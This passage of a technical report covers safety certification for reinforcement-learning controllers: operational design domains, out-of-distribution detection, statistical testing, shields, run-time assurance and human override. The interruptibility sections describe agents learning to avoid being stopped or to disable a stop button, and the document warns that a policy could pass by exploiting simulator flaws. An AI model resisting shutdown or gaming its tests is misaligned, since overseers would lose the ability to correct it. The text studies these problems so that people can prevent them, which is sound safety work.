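No simulator can cover every situation, so completeness needs a boundary. That boundary is the operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions under which a system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving. The definition quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) covers restrictions on the environment, location and time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. EASA has extended the idea to any AI-based system, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) explains, and a 2025 German specification applies it to railways. An example in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, limits a part's rotation in an image to 30 degrees either way and its displacement to 5 millimetres.

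Most work represents the ODD as a space with one dimension for each condition. A simple way to measure coverage is to divide each dimension into ranges and count the combinations tested. Ten conditions with five ranges each give about 9.8 million combinations, too many for most test programmes. Testers can instead require every pair of ranges from different conditions to occur together at least once, which leaves 1,125 pairs to cover. They can also weight each combination by how often it occurs in service and report the share of expected operating time that the tests represent. This weighting gives little credit for testing rare conditions, so a developer should report unweighted coverage as well.

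Test results can also set the boundary. The drone in *RL-STPA* avoided a simulated tree in every run in still air or a light breeze, in 95 per cent of runs with wind at 4.5 metres a second, and in 55 per cent at 9 metres a second. The paper concludes that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres a second. The evidence for this limit is weak. If 95 per cent means one failure in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 22 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Even 20 runs without a failure would show only that the rate is below 14 per cent.

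### Detecting departure from the ODD

A system can check some limits directly, such as wind speed, with a sensor. Other departures from expected conditions have no dedicated sensor, so researchers use out-of-distribution detectors, which compare current data with training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the declared limits do not always match the range of the training data. A drone may be within its declared wind limit and still meet a combination of gusts and obstacles that never occurred in training.

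Researchers also disagree about what "out of distribution" means in RL. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues apply the term to a transition whose probability in service differs from its probability in training. By this definition, a transition can be out of distribution even if it involves a familiar position, for example when a motor fault makes a familiar command produce the wrong movement.

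*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments. The best detector gave an abnormal moment a higher score than the matching normal one about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At its chosen threshold, it raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal time steps and took an average of 11 steps to detect a problem. InnoCube makes one decision a second, so that would mean three false alarms a minute and an 11-second delay, while a wheel can go from rest to its momentum limit in 15 seconds. The detector was much worse at noticing delayed observations, a common difference between simulators and real machines, and scored about 68 per cent on them in two environments.

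Poor test design can make a detector look better than it is. Many detectors' anomaly scores rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so comparing late abnormal moments with early normal ones can inflate their measured performance. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), an earlier benchmark by the same team, one detector's performance fell from 90 to 54 per cent when the researchers compared moments at the same point in each episode.

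### Whether detection makes RL safer

A detector improves safety only if the system responds well to the alarm. In *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025) had a simulated drone switch from a learned controller to a conventional one in unfamiliar surroundings. The table gives average completion times and success rates over 100 flights in two environments not used in training.

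| Environment | Learned controller | Switching | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small space with pillars | 71% (28 s) | 92% (51 s) | 94% (60 s) |
| Large cavern | 76% (38 s) | 84% (51 s) | 86% (133 s) |

Switching between the learned and conventional controllers was considerably more reliable than using the learned controller alone, but no more reliable than using the conventional controller alone. It was faster than the conventional controller, though by a large margin only in the cavern.

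*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) used a similar approach to control a simulated power grid. When the learned controller's uncertainty passed a threshold, a conventional optimiser took over. This removed 94 per cent of the excess constraint cost in critical situations, but the optimiser took over in 76 per cent of test episodes. Handing over the same share of episodes at random would have removed about 76 per cent of the excess cost on average, so using uncertainty to choose the episodes accounts for only part of the improvement.

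Zhang's results also show that detecting unusual conditions is different from detecting dangerous ones. Four standard detectors were very good at recognising unfamiliar episodes, but their scores had almost no correlation with the rise in constraint costs, compared with a correlation of 0.46 for Zhang's uncertainty measure. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, found the same problem when simulating a pole balanced on a cart. Changes to gravity or the pole often produced unfamiliar movements while the pole stayed up. They propose predicting whether the system is about to break a specific safety rule, although their method assumes error-free knowledge of the system's state and surroundings.

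These experiments, all in simulation, support using out-of-distribution detection to trigger a good backup controller, but not treating it as proof of safety. A detector that is a neural network also needs its own safety evidence and its own operational design domain (ODD).

### How many trials are enough

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs enough clean trials to make that chance at most 5 per cent:

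$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this gives the roughly 3,000 trials mentioned earlier. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,740 in total. For a limit of one failure per billion hours, the tester needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 342,000 years. A cluster running 10,000 simulations at 100 times real speed could complete those hours in 125 days. The result would apply only to the simulated system, and more trials would not correct an error in the simulator.

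The trials must also be independent. Running 3,000 episodes from the same 50 starting positions provides much less information than 3,000 random starts. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 3,000-trial test. If a developer retrains it 20 times without improving it and tests every version, the chance that at least one will pass is 64 per cent. A test report should therefore state how many versions the developer tested.

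### Rare-event sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of a scenario $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a drone meets an extreme gust on one flight in a million and crashes on half of those flights. With ordinary sampling, a tester would need an average of 2 million simulated flights to see one crash. If the tester puts an extreme gust into half of the simulated flights, 1,000 flights produce about 250 crashes. Weighting each crash by 2 in a million and dividing the total by 1,000 flights gives the correct crash rate of about 1 in 2 million.

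This works only if the tests cover every important way to fail. Suppose low sun also blinds the drone's camera on one flight in 100,000, always causing a crash. The true crash rate is then 21 times the estimate, but the 1,000 flights have only about a 1 per cent chance of including such a case. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) and *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) both discuss this weakness, and the second notes that estimates become less stable when there are several separate regions of failure. The method also depends on knowing the real probabilities. If extreme gusts are ten times as common as the tester believes, the estimate for gust crashes will be a tenth of the true rate.

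Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps, as *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains. A tester might define six decreasing distances from an obstacle, the last of them zero. If a drone has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the first distance, and the same chance of getting from each distance to the next, the probability of a collision is one in a million. A thousand simulations per step would be enough for a rough estimate. The method works best for failures that develop gradually, because a sudden loss of power isn't preceded by a series of near misses.

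### DEPLOY-RL

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) combine a targeted search for failures with a rule for deciding whether to deploy a policy in *DEPLOY-RL*. They tested this method on a simulated paper mill and a standard chemical plant simulation. The process starts with a "deployment contract", which specifies the expected operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure probability (5 per cent), the error limit for the decision (10 per cent) and a conventional backup controller.

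Each simulation gives the policy a score that falls with constraint violations, severe outcomes and slow recovery, and a score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A violation rate of 10 per cent lowers the score by only 0.05, so a run can count as a success despite frequent violations. After 50 initial simulations, a statistical model predicts the score under conditions not yet tried. The search then picks conditions that have a predicted score close to 0.8, have an uncertain prediction, or are likely under the contract. The search needed an average of 152 simulations per policy, compared with 185 for the most efficient alternative.

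A neural network uses the search results to predict the probability that the policy is unsafe, meaning it fails in more than 5 per cent of the contract's conditions. Because the network can underestimate this risk, Jang and colleagues run it on 500 other policies that they have already tested. They record how far it underestimated the risk of each one, and choose a margin large enough to cover the error for about 90 per cent of them. If the predicted risk plus this margin is at most 5 per cent, the decision is to deploy. If the predicted risk alone is above 5 per cent, the decision is not to deploy. Otherwise the method abstains and the backup controller runs the plant.

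The theorem guarantees that a policy has at most a 10 per cent chance of being both unsafe and approved. Like Haroon and Fleming's guarantee for training data, this guarantee does not limit the share of approved policies that are unsafe. If fewer than a tenth of all policies were unsafe, approving every policy would satisfy it.

The proof assumes that the new policy comes from the same process as the 500 calibration policies. A developer who trains many policies and submits the best one breaks this assumption. The calibration tests must also use fresh conditions, not those the search selected, and the network must stay fixed. In the experiments, 4.4 per cent of approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best competing method, and the method reached a definite decision for 88.6 per cent of policies. When operating conditions differed from the contract by 30 per cent,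 19.4 per cent of approved policies were unsafe, or 9.2 per cent with regular recalibration.

Jang and colleagues call their guarantees "simulator-relative" and recommend checking the simulator against the real plant and starting in shadow mode. They also say the method should not replace certification in fields such as aviation. An acceptable failure probability of 5 per cent would be far too high for most aircraft systems.

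### What a simulator requirement should ask for

Certification should require the applicant to declare the ODD, list the conditions the simulator cannot reproduce, and explain how the system will detect that it has left the ODD. The applicant should then compare the simulator with real recordings not used to tune it. Jang and colleagues did this for the paper mill, checking the range of values, how they changed over time, and how the process responded to sudden changes in its controls. The applicant should test the edges of the ODD as well as normal operation, and state an error limit for each quantity that affects safety.

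Someone other than the developer should carry out this validation and choose the approval tests. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* already gives the verification plan to an independent team. Where the risk justifies the expense, that team should use a separately built simulator, so that a policy cannot pass by exploiting a flaw in the training simulator. Some real tests are still needed, because two teams can make the same wrong assumption. Stricter rules could apply where failure would be worse, and a certification scheme proposed for aviation already includes graded requirements for simulators.

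For any claimed failure rate, the applicant should report the numbers of trials and failures, how the conditions were sampled and how many versions of the policy were tested. If the tests used importance sampling, the applicant should also report the evidence for the real probabilities and a separate search for failures that the sampling may have missed.

Version control should link every result to the simulator code, parameter values, random seeds and policy weights that produced it. For example, if engineers discovered after approval that a satellite's wheel-speed readings were unreliable at low speeds, they could use these records to find every test in which a wheel had entered that range. After a change to the simulator, the independent team should repeat the validation and any approval tests that the change could affect.

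## Shields and backup controllers

A policy that passes all its tests may still command something dangerous in an untested situation. A shield is a component that checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or replaces any that could break a safety rule. If the shield works, the system follows the rule regardless of what the policy has learned.

### Building a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield automatically. In one example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and learns to keep the heating bill low. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

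The designers begin by writing these rules in temporal logic. Besides $\mathbf{G}$ ("always"), they need $\mathbf{X}$ ("at the next step"), with one step per second:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{level} > 0) \wedge \mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100) \wedge \mathbf{G}\bigl((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow \mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed}\bigr)$$

The last part means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more seconds. A matching rule covers opening.

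The next step is to build an abstract model of the tank, which leaves out everything that doesn't affect the rules, including the heater. It includes only the flow rates. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, nothing flows in when it is closed, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The model can be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real tank could do.

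A program then treats the problem as a game in which the controller chooses the valve setting and the environment chooses the worst possible flows within their limits. The program starts with all the states that satisfy the rules and removes any state from which no valve setting is certain to lead to another remaining state. Each removal can make other states unsafe, so the program repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the controller can keep to the rules forever. The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

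The shield allows an action only if that action is certain to keep the tank in the winning region. It blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing flows out. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres during three seconds with the valve closed.

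A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. Designers can add the second kind to a finished policy without retraining it. In a simulated driving task, an unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues divide provably safe methods into three classes by how they change the action. Suppose a robot may approach a wall at up to 5 metres a second, and its policy would choose 8 without a restriction. With *action masking*, the policy can choose only speeds from 0 to 5. With *action replacement*, the shield replaces the 8 with a safe action, which may be random or a fixed response such as stopping. With *action projection*, the shield selects the safe speed closest to 8, which is 5.

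The study compared the three methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five RL algorithms and ten training runs for each. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. Penalising the agent whenever the shield intervened raised the reward further and made interventions rarer. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the optimisation with no solution, so it still needed a backup action. In both tasks, the agent must hold a machine near a balanced position that is also the safest position, so the ranking may not carry over to tasks in which speed and safety conflict.

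Projection can also make learning harder. Requests for 8, 12 and 20 metres a second all become 5 and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from the reward which request was closest to safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing. They recommend a penalty that grows with the distance between the requested action and the safe one. They also tried building the projection into the policy network, so that training could take account of it directly. With suitable corrections, this approach often performed as well as a separate filter or better, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

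According to *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), aliasing can stop learning altogether if the filter changes most of the agent's actions early in training. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) points out that the nearest safe action may be a poor one in the long run. For example, if a car is heading for an obstacle, braking may be the smallest correction, but steering around the obstacle would get the car to its destination.

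### Barrier functions and run-time assurance

Many projection methods use a control barrier function. This is a function $h(s)$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows an action only if

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa\, h(s)$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The system may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. For the robot, let $h$ be its distance from the wall in metres and $\kappa$ be 0.5 per second. The limit is then 5 metres a second at a distance of 10 metres and 1 metre a second at 2 metres. This simple version assumes that the robot changes speed instantly. A heavy vehicle needs a function that includes its braking distance, and finding a suitable function for a complicated machine can be very difficult.

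Engineers used monitors with backup controllers, an approach they call run-time assurance, long before RL became popular. In its simplest form, the simplex architecture, a monitor switches from the main controller to a trusted backup when the system is about to leave a safe set. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of deciding when to switch. An explicit monitor checks the state against a safe set that engineers defined beforehand. An implicit monitor simulates what would happen if the backup took over after the proposed action, so engineers don't have to define the set, but this takes more computing at every step.

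The main example is a small spacecraft docking with a larger one. Its speed limit is 0.2 metres a second, plus about 0.002 metres a second for every metre between them, so it can move at up to 0.41 metres a second at 100 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres. An engineer can check a rule like this by hand.

The standards organisation ASTM International publishes F3269, a practice for run-time assurance of aircraft. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems more generally. Its architecture combines a "complex function", which could be a learned policy, with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. This architecture is meant to bound the behaviour of a component that nobody can fully verify, but the practice does not supply the safety rule or the proof that a particular backup works.

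### Shields that allow some risk

The shield for the water tank relies on there always being an action that is safe whatever happens. On a public road there may be no such action, because another driver can always swerve. The probabilistic shield of Jansen and colleagues therefore compares risks. For each action $a$, a program calculates $p(a)$, the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if

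$$\delta \cdot p(a) \le p_{\min}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest risk available in that state and $\delta$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strict the shield is. Suppose a car can brake, with a violation probability of 0.01, stay in its lane, with 0.04, or overtake, with 0.20.

| $\delta$ | Highest risk allowed | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | Brake |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | Brake |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | Brake, stay in lane |
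| 0.04 | 0.25 | Brake, stay in lane, overtake |

Because the rule is relative, it always leaves the agent at least one action, but it can be very lax in dangerous states. If the safest action had a risk of 0.20, a shield with $\delta = 0.2$ would allow even an action certain to cause a collision. Designers can avoid this by making $\delta$ depend on the state, which Jansen and colleagues allow.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the current action, although the shield doesn't require it to. The agent may choose another slightly risky action at the next step, and these small risks add up. An independent risk of 0.001 per step gives about a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent would require a risk of about 0.00001 per step.

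### The appeal to a certifier

A shield separates the large learned policy, which nobody can fully verify, from a small part of the system that developers may be able to verify. The tank's shield is a finite table derived from a written rule, and one of the backup controllers Hamilton and colleagues used for a pendulum is a single line of arithmetic. Developers could build the monitor, the switch and the backup to a high assurance level and treat the learned policy as untrusted.

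The safety proof also still holds after retraining. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a valid filter keeps the system safe with any sequence of policies from any RL algorithm. A developer who changes the reward would have to repeat the performance tests but could keep the safety proof, as long as the rule, the machine and its operating conditions stayed the same.

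Oh and colleagues also prove that a safety filter need not reduce performance if it is perfect, meaning that it blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones. The best policy trained and deployed with such a filter achieves as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. Real filters are only approximations. Oh and colleagues note that calculating the safe set exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables. A satellite like InnoCube has nine, counting orientation, rotation rate and wheel speed on three axes.

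In experiments with a simulated car, a filter that simulated the backup controller before each action allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. The first filter had an advantage it would lack on many machines, because the car could always stop and a stationary car was safe by definition.

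### What the guarantee depends on

A shield's guarantee covers only environments that match its model. If the tank's inlet can deliver 2.5 litres a second instead of the 2 in the model, the shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could contain 100.5 litres. In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, the game counts as won if the environment does something that the model rules out. Every action then counts as safe, so a shield built this way would no longer block any action. A certified shield should instead hand over to a backup controller when it detects a mismatch.

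A level gauge that reads 3 litres too low has a similar effect, since the agent could open the valve at a true level of 96 litres. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the perception system needs verification too, because a shield can check an action only if the state is measured to within a stated error. If the policy and the monitor share a sensor, one fault can give both the wrong state.

A monitor has to allow for the time a backup takes to act. At full torque, each of InnoCube's wheels gains 2 millinewton-metre-seconds of momentum per second, up to a limit of 30. If a backup needed three seconds to take effect, including measurement delay, the wheel could gain another 6 in that time, so the monitor would have to act at 24, or at 23 if its reading could be 1 too low. The check also takes time. The implicit monitor for Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum simulates up to 100 steps of the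 backup before each action, and the pendulum needs a new action every 0.05 seconds.

The backup controller has to work from every state in which it might take over, including fast or awkward ones that the conventional controller would never have reached by itself. It also has to bring the system to a safe state. Stopping is a natural backup for a road vehicle, but driverless taxis in San Francisco blocked fire crews when they stopped to avoid a crash. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its backup may have to fly a holding pattern or land, and both depend on fuel, weather and other traffic.

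A shield also enforces only the rules its designers wrote. The tank's shield would let the agent scald someone, because none of its rules covers temperature.

### Do agents come to depend on the filter?

An agent that trains with a filter may never learn to avoid danger by itself. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents with different algorithms, filters and penalties, then tested each one with the filter on and off. They found that agents sometimes depended on the filter. The table gives the success rates for one algorithm with an implicit simplex filter, averaged over ten training runs.

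| Task | Penalty for triggering the filter | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

A penalty made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out. Agents trained the same way also differed, so whether dependence developed was partly due to chance.

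Success rates can hide an agent's dependence on its safety filter. Agents trained with an explicit filter and no penalty docked successfully in two dimensions 85 per cent of the time with the filter on and 83 per cent with it off. But without the filter they broke the speed limits an average of 155 times per episode, in episodes that lasted about 230 steps. Agents trained with a penalty broke them about once per episode.

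Hamilton and colleagues got their most reliable results by training without a filter and penalising violations directly, which is acceptable when the accidents are only simulated. Other researchers recommend training with the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that this sped up learning, improved final performance and reduced chattering, in which the filter makes rapid, repeated corrections. The findings are compatible because Hamilton and colleagues evaluated agents mainly with the filter off, while the later paper evaluated the complete system with the filter on.

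Recent papers mostly treat the filter as permanent. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) states that the guarantee does not carry over to a policy without its filter, so the filter must remain in place after deployment. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots use the same filter in training and deployment, and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a training term that rewards the policy for proposing actions close to those the filter would allow.

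A policy's dependence on its filter still matters if the filter stays on, because no filter is perfect. Suppose a filter misses one unsafe action in 10,000. If a policy proposes an unsafe action once every 100 hours, the filter will miss one about once in a million hours. If a dependent policy proposes 100 an hour, the same filter will miss one about every 100 hours, so only the first system might be acceptable.

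### Learning the backup as well

Most shields need a model or a backup controller that engineers supply. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a method that can learn both. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. Before each action, the shield estimates the risk of taking the task policy's action and following the backup policy from then on. If the risk is above the budget for that step, the backup policy acts instead.

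The step budgets add up to no more than the total risk the designers permit. For a total of 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, equal shares would be 0.001 per cent each. This limit prevents small risks from accumulating unnoticed, provided the backup's own risk from the starting state also fits within the total. Equal shares tend to make the shield too cautious, so Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running budget, from which they subtract only the immediate risk of each step.

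RECREG has three modes, and what the designers know beforehand determines when the guarantee begins.

| Mode | What the designers know | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The probability of every outcome of every action | From the start of training |
| Model-based | No probabilities, so the system estimates them by counting outcomes | After the agent has tried every action in every state often enough |
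| Model-free | No probabilities, so the system learns the risks directly | After learning has converged |

The model-based guarantee can require an enormous amount of experience. The amount grows with $(H/\varepsilon')^2\,|S|$, where $H$ is the number of steps within which danger becomes apparent, $\varepsilon'$ is the permitted error in the risk estimate and $|S|$ is the number of states. With 10 steps, an error of 0.001 and 100 states, it requires 10 billion tries of each action in each state, before a logarithmic factor and a constant. The guarantee holds only after these tries, which include the dangerous actions, so it can't protect people near a real machine during training.

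In exact mode, RECREG earned more reward than an earlier probabilistic shield, ProbShield, on all four of the small simulated tasks on which Goodall and Belardinelli compared them. The required probability of safety ranged from 95 to 99 per cent, and each method fell slightly short of it on one task, by about as much as sampling error would explain. The model-based and model-free versions also met their targets in almost all of the small test environments, with misses mainly in the larger ones, which is much better than the theoretical bound implies.

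A version that uses neural networks reduced violations in the video game *Seaquest*, where one rule required a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned model of the game. *FAITH* (2026) also relies on a learned component, because calculating the nearest safe action can take too long for machines with many joints. A neural network supplies the correction instead, so the safety property holds only "up to learning errors".

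A shield is trusted mainly because its backup controller is supposed to be simple, but a learned backup needs safety evidence of its own, as does a learned out-of-distribution detector. RECREG's exact mode avoids this problem for small, fully understood systems because an independent program can recompute every risk.

### Writing the requirement

A requirement for a shield should first state the safety rule in both formal notation and plain language, and link it to the hazard it addresses. The applicant should then list every assumption in the shield's model, such as the maximum inflow or the strongest disturbance, with supporting measurements and a way to monitor each assumption in service.

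The time limit should cover the time from measurement to physical effect, using the slowest case that the applicant can justify. The switching threshold should follow from that limit and the largest sensor error. For the satellite described above, with its assumed delay and error, part of the requirement might read: "If the measured momentum of any wheel reaches 23 millinewton-metre-seconds, the backup controller takes over, and the wheel stops gaining momentum within three seconds of the measurement." The applicant would also have to show that the backup can bring the satellite to a stable state from every condition in which the monitor might trigger, and hold it there until an operator responds.

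If the shield permits some risk, the applicant should state the total risk allowed per mission and show how the limits for each step add up to it. The applicant should also identify any learned part of the shield and give its measured rate of missed violations, with a confidence level. Testing only ordinary situations could understate this rate. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that if the shield wrongly allows unsafe actions with high rewards early in training, the policy may get stuck proposing them. Testers should therefore search for unsafe actions that the shield accepts.

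The applicant should test the system with the shield on and, in simulation, with it off, and report rule violations and task success for both. The rate at which the shield intervenes should have an upper limit, because this rate determines how much harm a missed action or a failed monitor could cause. After retraining, the applicant could keep the shield's proof but should measure the intervention rate again. A sharp rise should trigger a review even if the system has not broken any rule.

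## Human override

A shield enforces only the rules its designers thought of, but a person watching the system may notice a danger that no rule covers. The person's intervention counts as a safety measure only if it takes effect before the harm occurs. In RL, it also must not disrupt later training, which is difficult to ensure.

"Human in the loop" can mean several arrangements. A person may approve each action before the system carries it out, as a controller would with an air traffic agent that only recommends turns. This suits slow decisions, but InnoCube's policy issues a command every second, so an operator would have to approve 900 in a 15-minute experiment. A person may instead supervise while the system acts and step in when something looks wrong, as a safety driver does in an automated car. Some operators can only stop the system. During training, a person may replace an agent's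 bad action with a better one.

Unlike a correction, a stop often isn't meant to change the policy. If someone halts a warehouse robot to let a visitor pass, the robot should not learn to avoid that aisle.

### How interruptions distort learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. The designers want it to prefer the outdoor job. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward. The average reward for an outdoor trip falls to 0.5 (ignoring the time spent going out), so the robot learns to stay inside.

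This happens because staying indoors brings a higher return, even if the robot has no concept of a person or a stop button. If the robot could also disable the button, training could favour that for the same reason. Conversely, if the person who stops the robot also brings in its box, and the robot receives the reward, training will favour behaviour that gets it stopped.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. For instance, if people mostly stop the robot when it drives too fast, the remaining data will make fast driving look safer than it is.

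### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, not as an event in the environment. In a Markov decision process, the agent's actual behaviour is then

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the interruption policy, such as "stop moving". $I(s)$ is the designers' rule for when to interrupt, for example 1 when the operator's signal has arrived and 0 otherwise. The number $\theta_t$, between 0 and 1, caps the probability that the interruption takes effect at step $t$.

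The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left( V_t^{*} - V_t^{\pi} \right) = 0$$

with probability 1. $V_t^{*}$ and $V_t^{\pi}$ are the returns to expect from step $t$ onwards under the best policy and under $\pi$, if nobody interrupts again. Both start from the situation that the interrupted agent has actually reached. In other words, after enough learning the agent chooses as well as if there would never be another interruption. (A weaker version requires only the average gap to vanish.)

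Some common algorithms already have this property. Q-learning, a value-based method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state. After each step it moves the estimate towards

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

which uses the best next action, whether or not the agent took it. Sarsa, a similar method, moves its estimate towards

$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

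where $a_{t+1}$ is the action that the agent really took next. Suppose the step itself earns nothing, the discount factor is 0.9, and in the next state the best action is worth 10 and a forced stop is worth 0. Q-learning's target is 9 even if someone stops the agent. Sarsa's target is 9 without a stop and 0 with one, so if stops occur half the time it averages 4.5, and the agent learns to avoid that state. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by drawing the next action in the formula from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption forces it to do something else.

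The proofs for both algorithms require a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Machines that can break do not meet the reachability condition. The result also applies to the limit of endless learning and does not bound the distortion after a given number of interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which include policy-gradient algorithms, can easily be made safely interruptible.

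A certifier should look closely at $\theta_t$, the probability that the agent obeys an active stop signal. An agent that always obeyed might never explore past the point where people stop it, so the proofs allow it to ignore the signal some of the time. In one permitted schedule, $\theta_t = 1 - c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to the state and $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, the agent still ignores an active signal at one step in ten after 100 visits. No authority should accept a stop button that works 90 per cent of the time on a machine that can hurt someone. A smaller $c$ makes the button more dependable but slows exploration.

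The simplest solution, which Orseau and Armstrong point out, is to let the agent learn the best policy without interruptions and add the interruption mechanism afterwards. A policy trained in a simulator and deployed with fixed weights can then obey every stop command without learning from it. The problem returns if the system keeps learning in service, or if developers retrain it on service data.

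Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct. In practice, people often press the button because it isn't. An agent that learns nothing from those stops will keep needing them, so the developers have to study the stops and change the reward themselves. Scheduled interruptions are also an open problem, because the agent should prepare for them. Under InnoCube's 15-minute limit, for example, a policy that accounted for the deadline would avoid starting a fast turn at minute 14.

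### The off-switch game

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) places this work within research on corrigibility, which concerns agents that do not resist correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, takes a different approach to the same problem. It models a robot that is unsure how much a person values a proposed action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

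Suppose the robot gives the action a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the true value and blocks only bad actions, waiting for the person's decision is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by letting the person decide whether to switch it off, because it is uncertain about the action's value.

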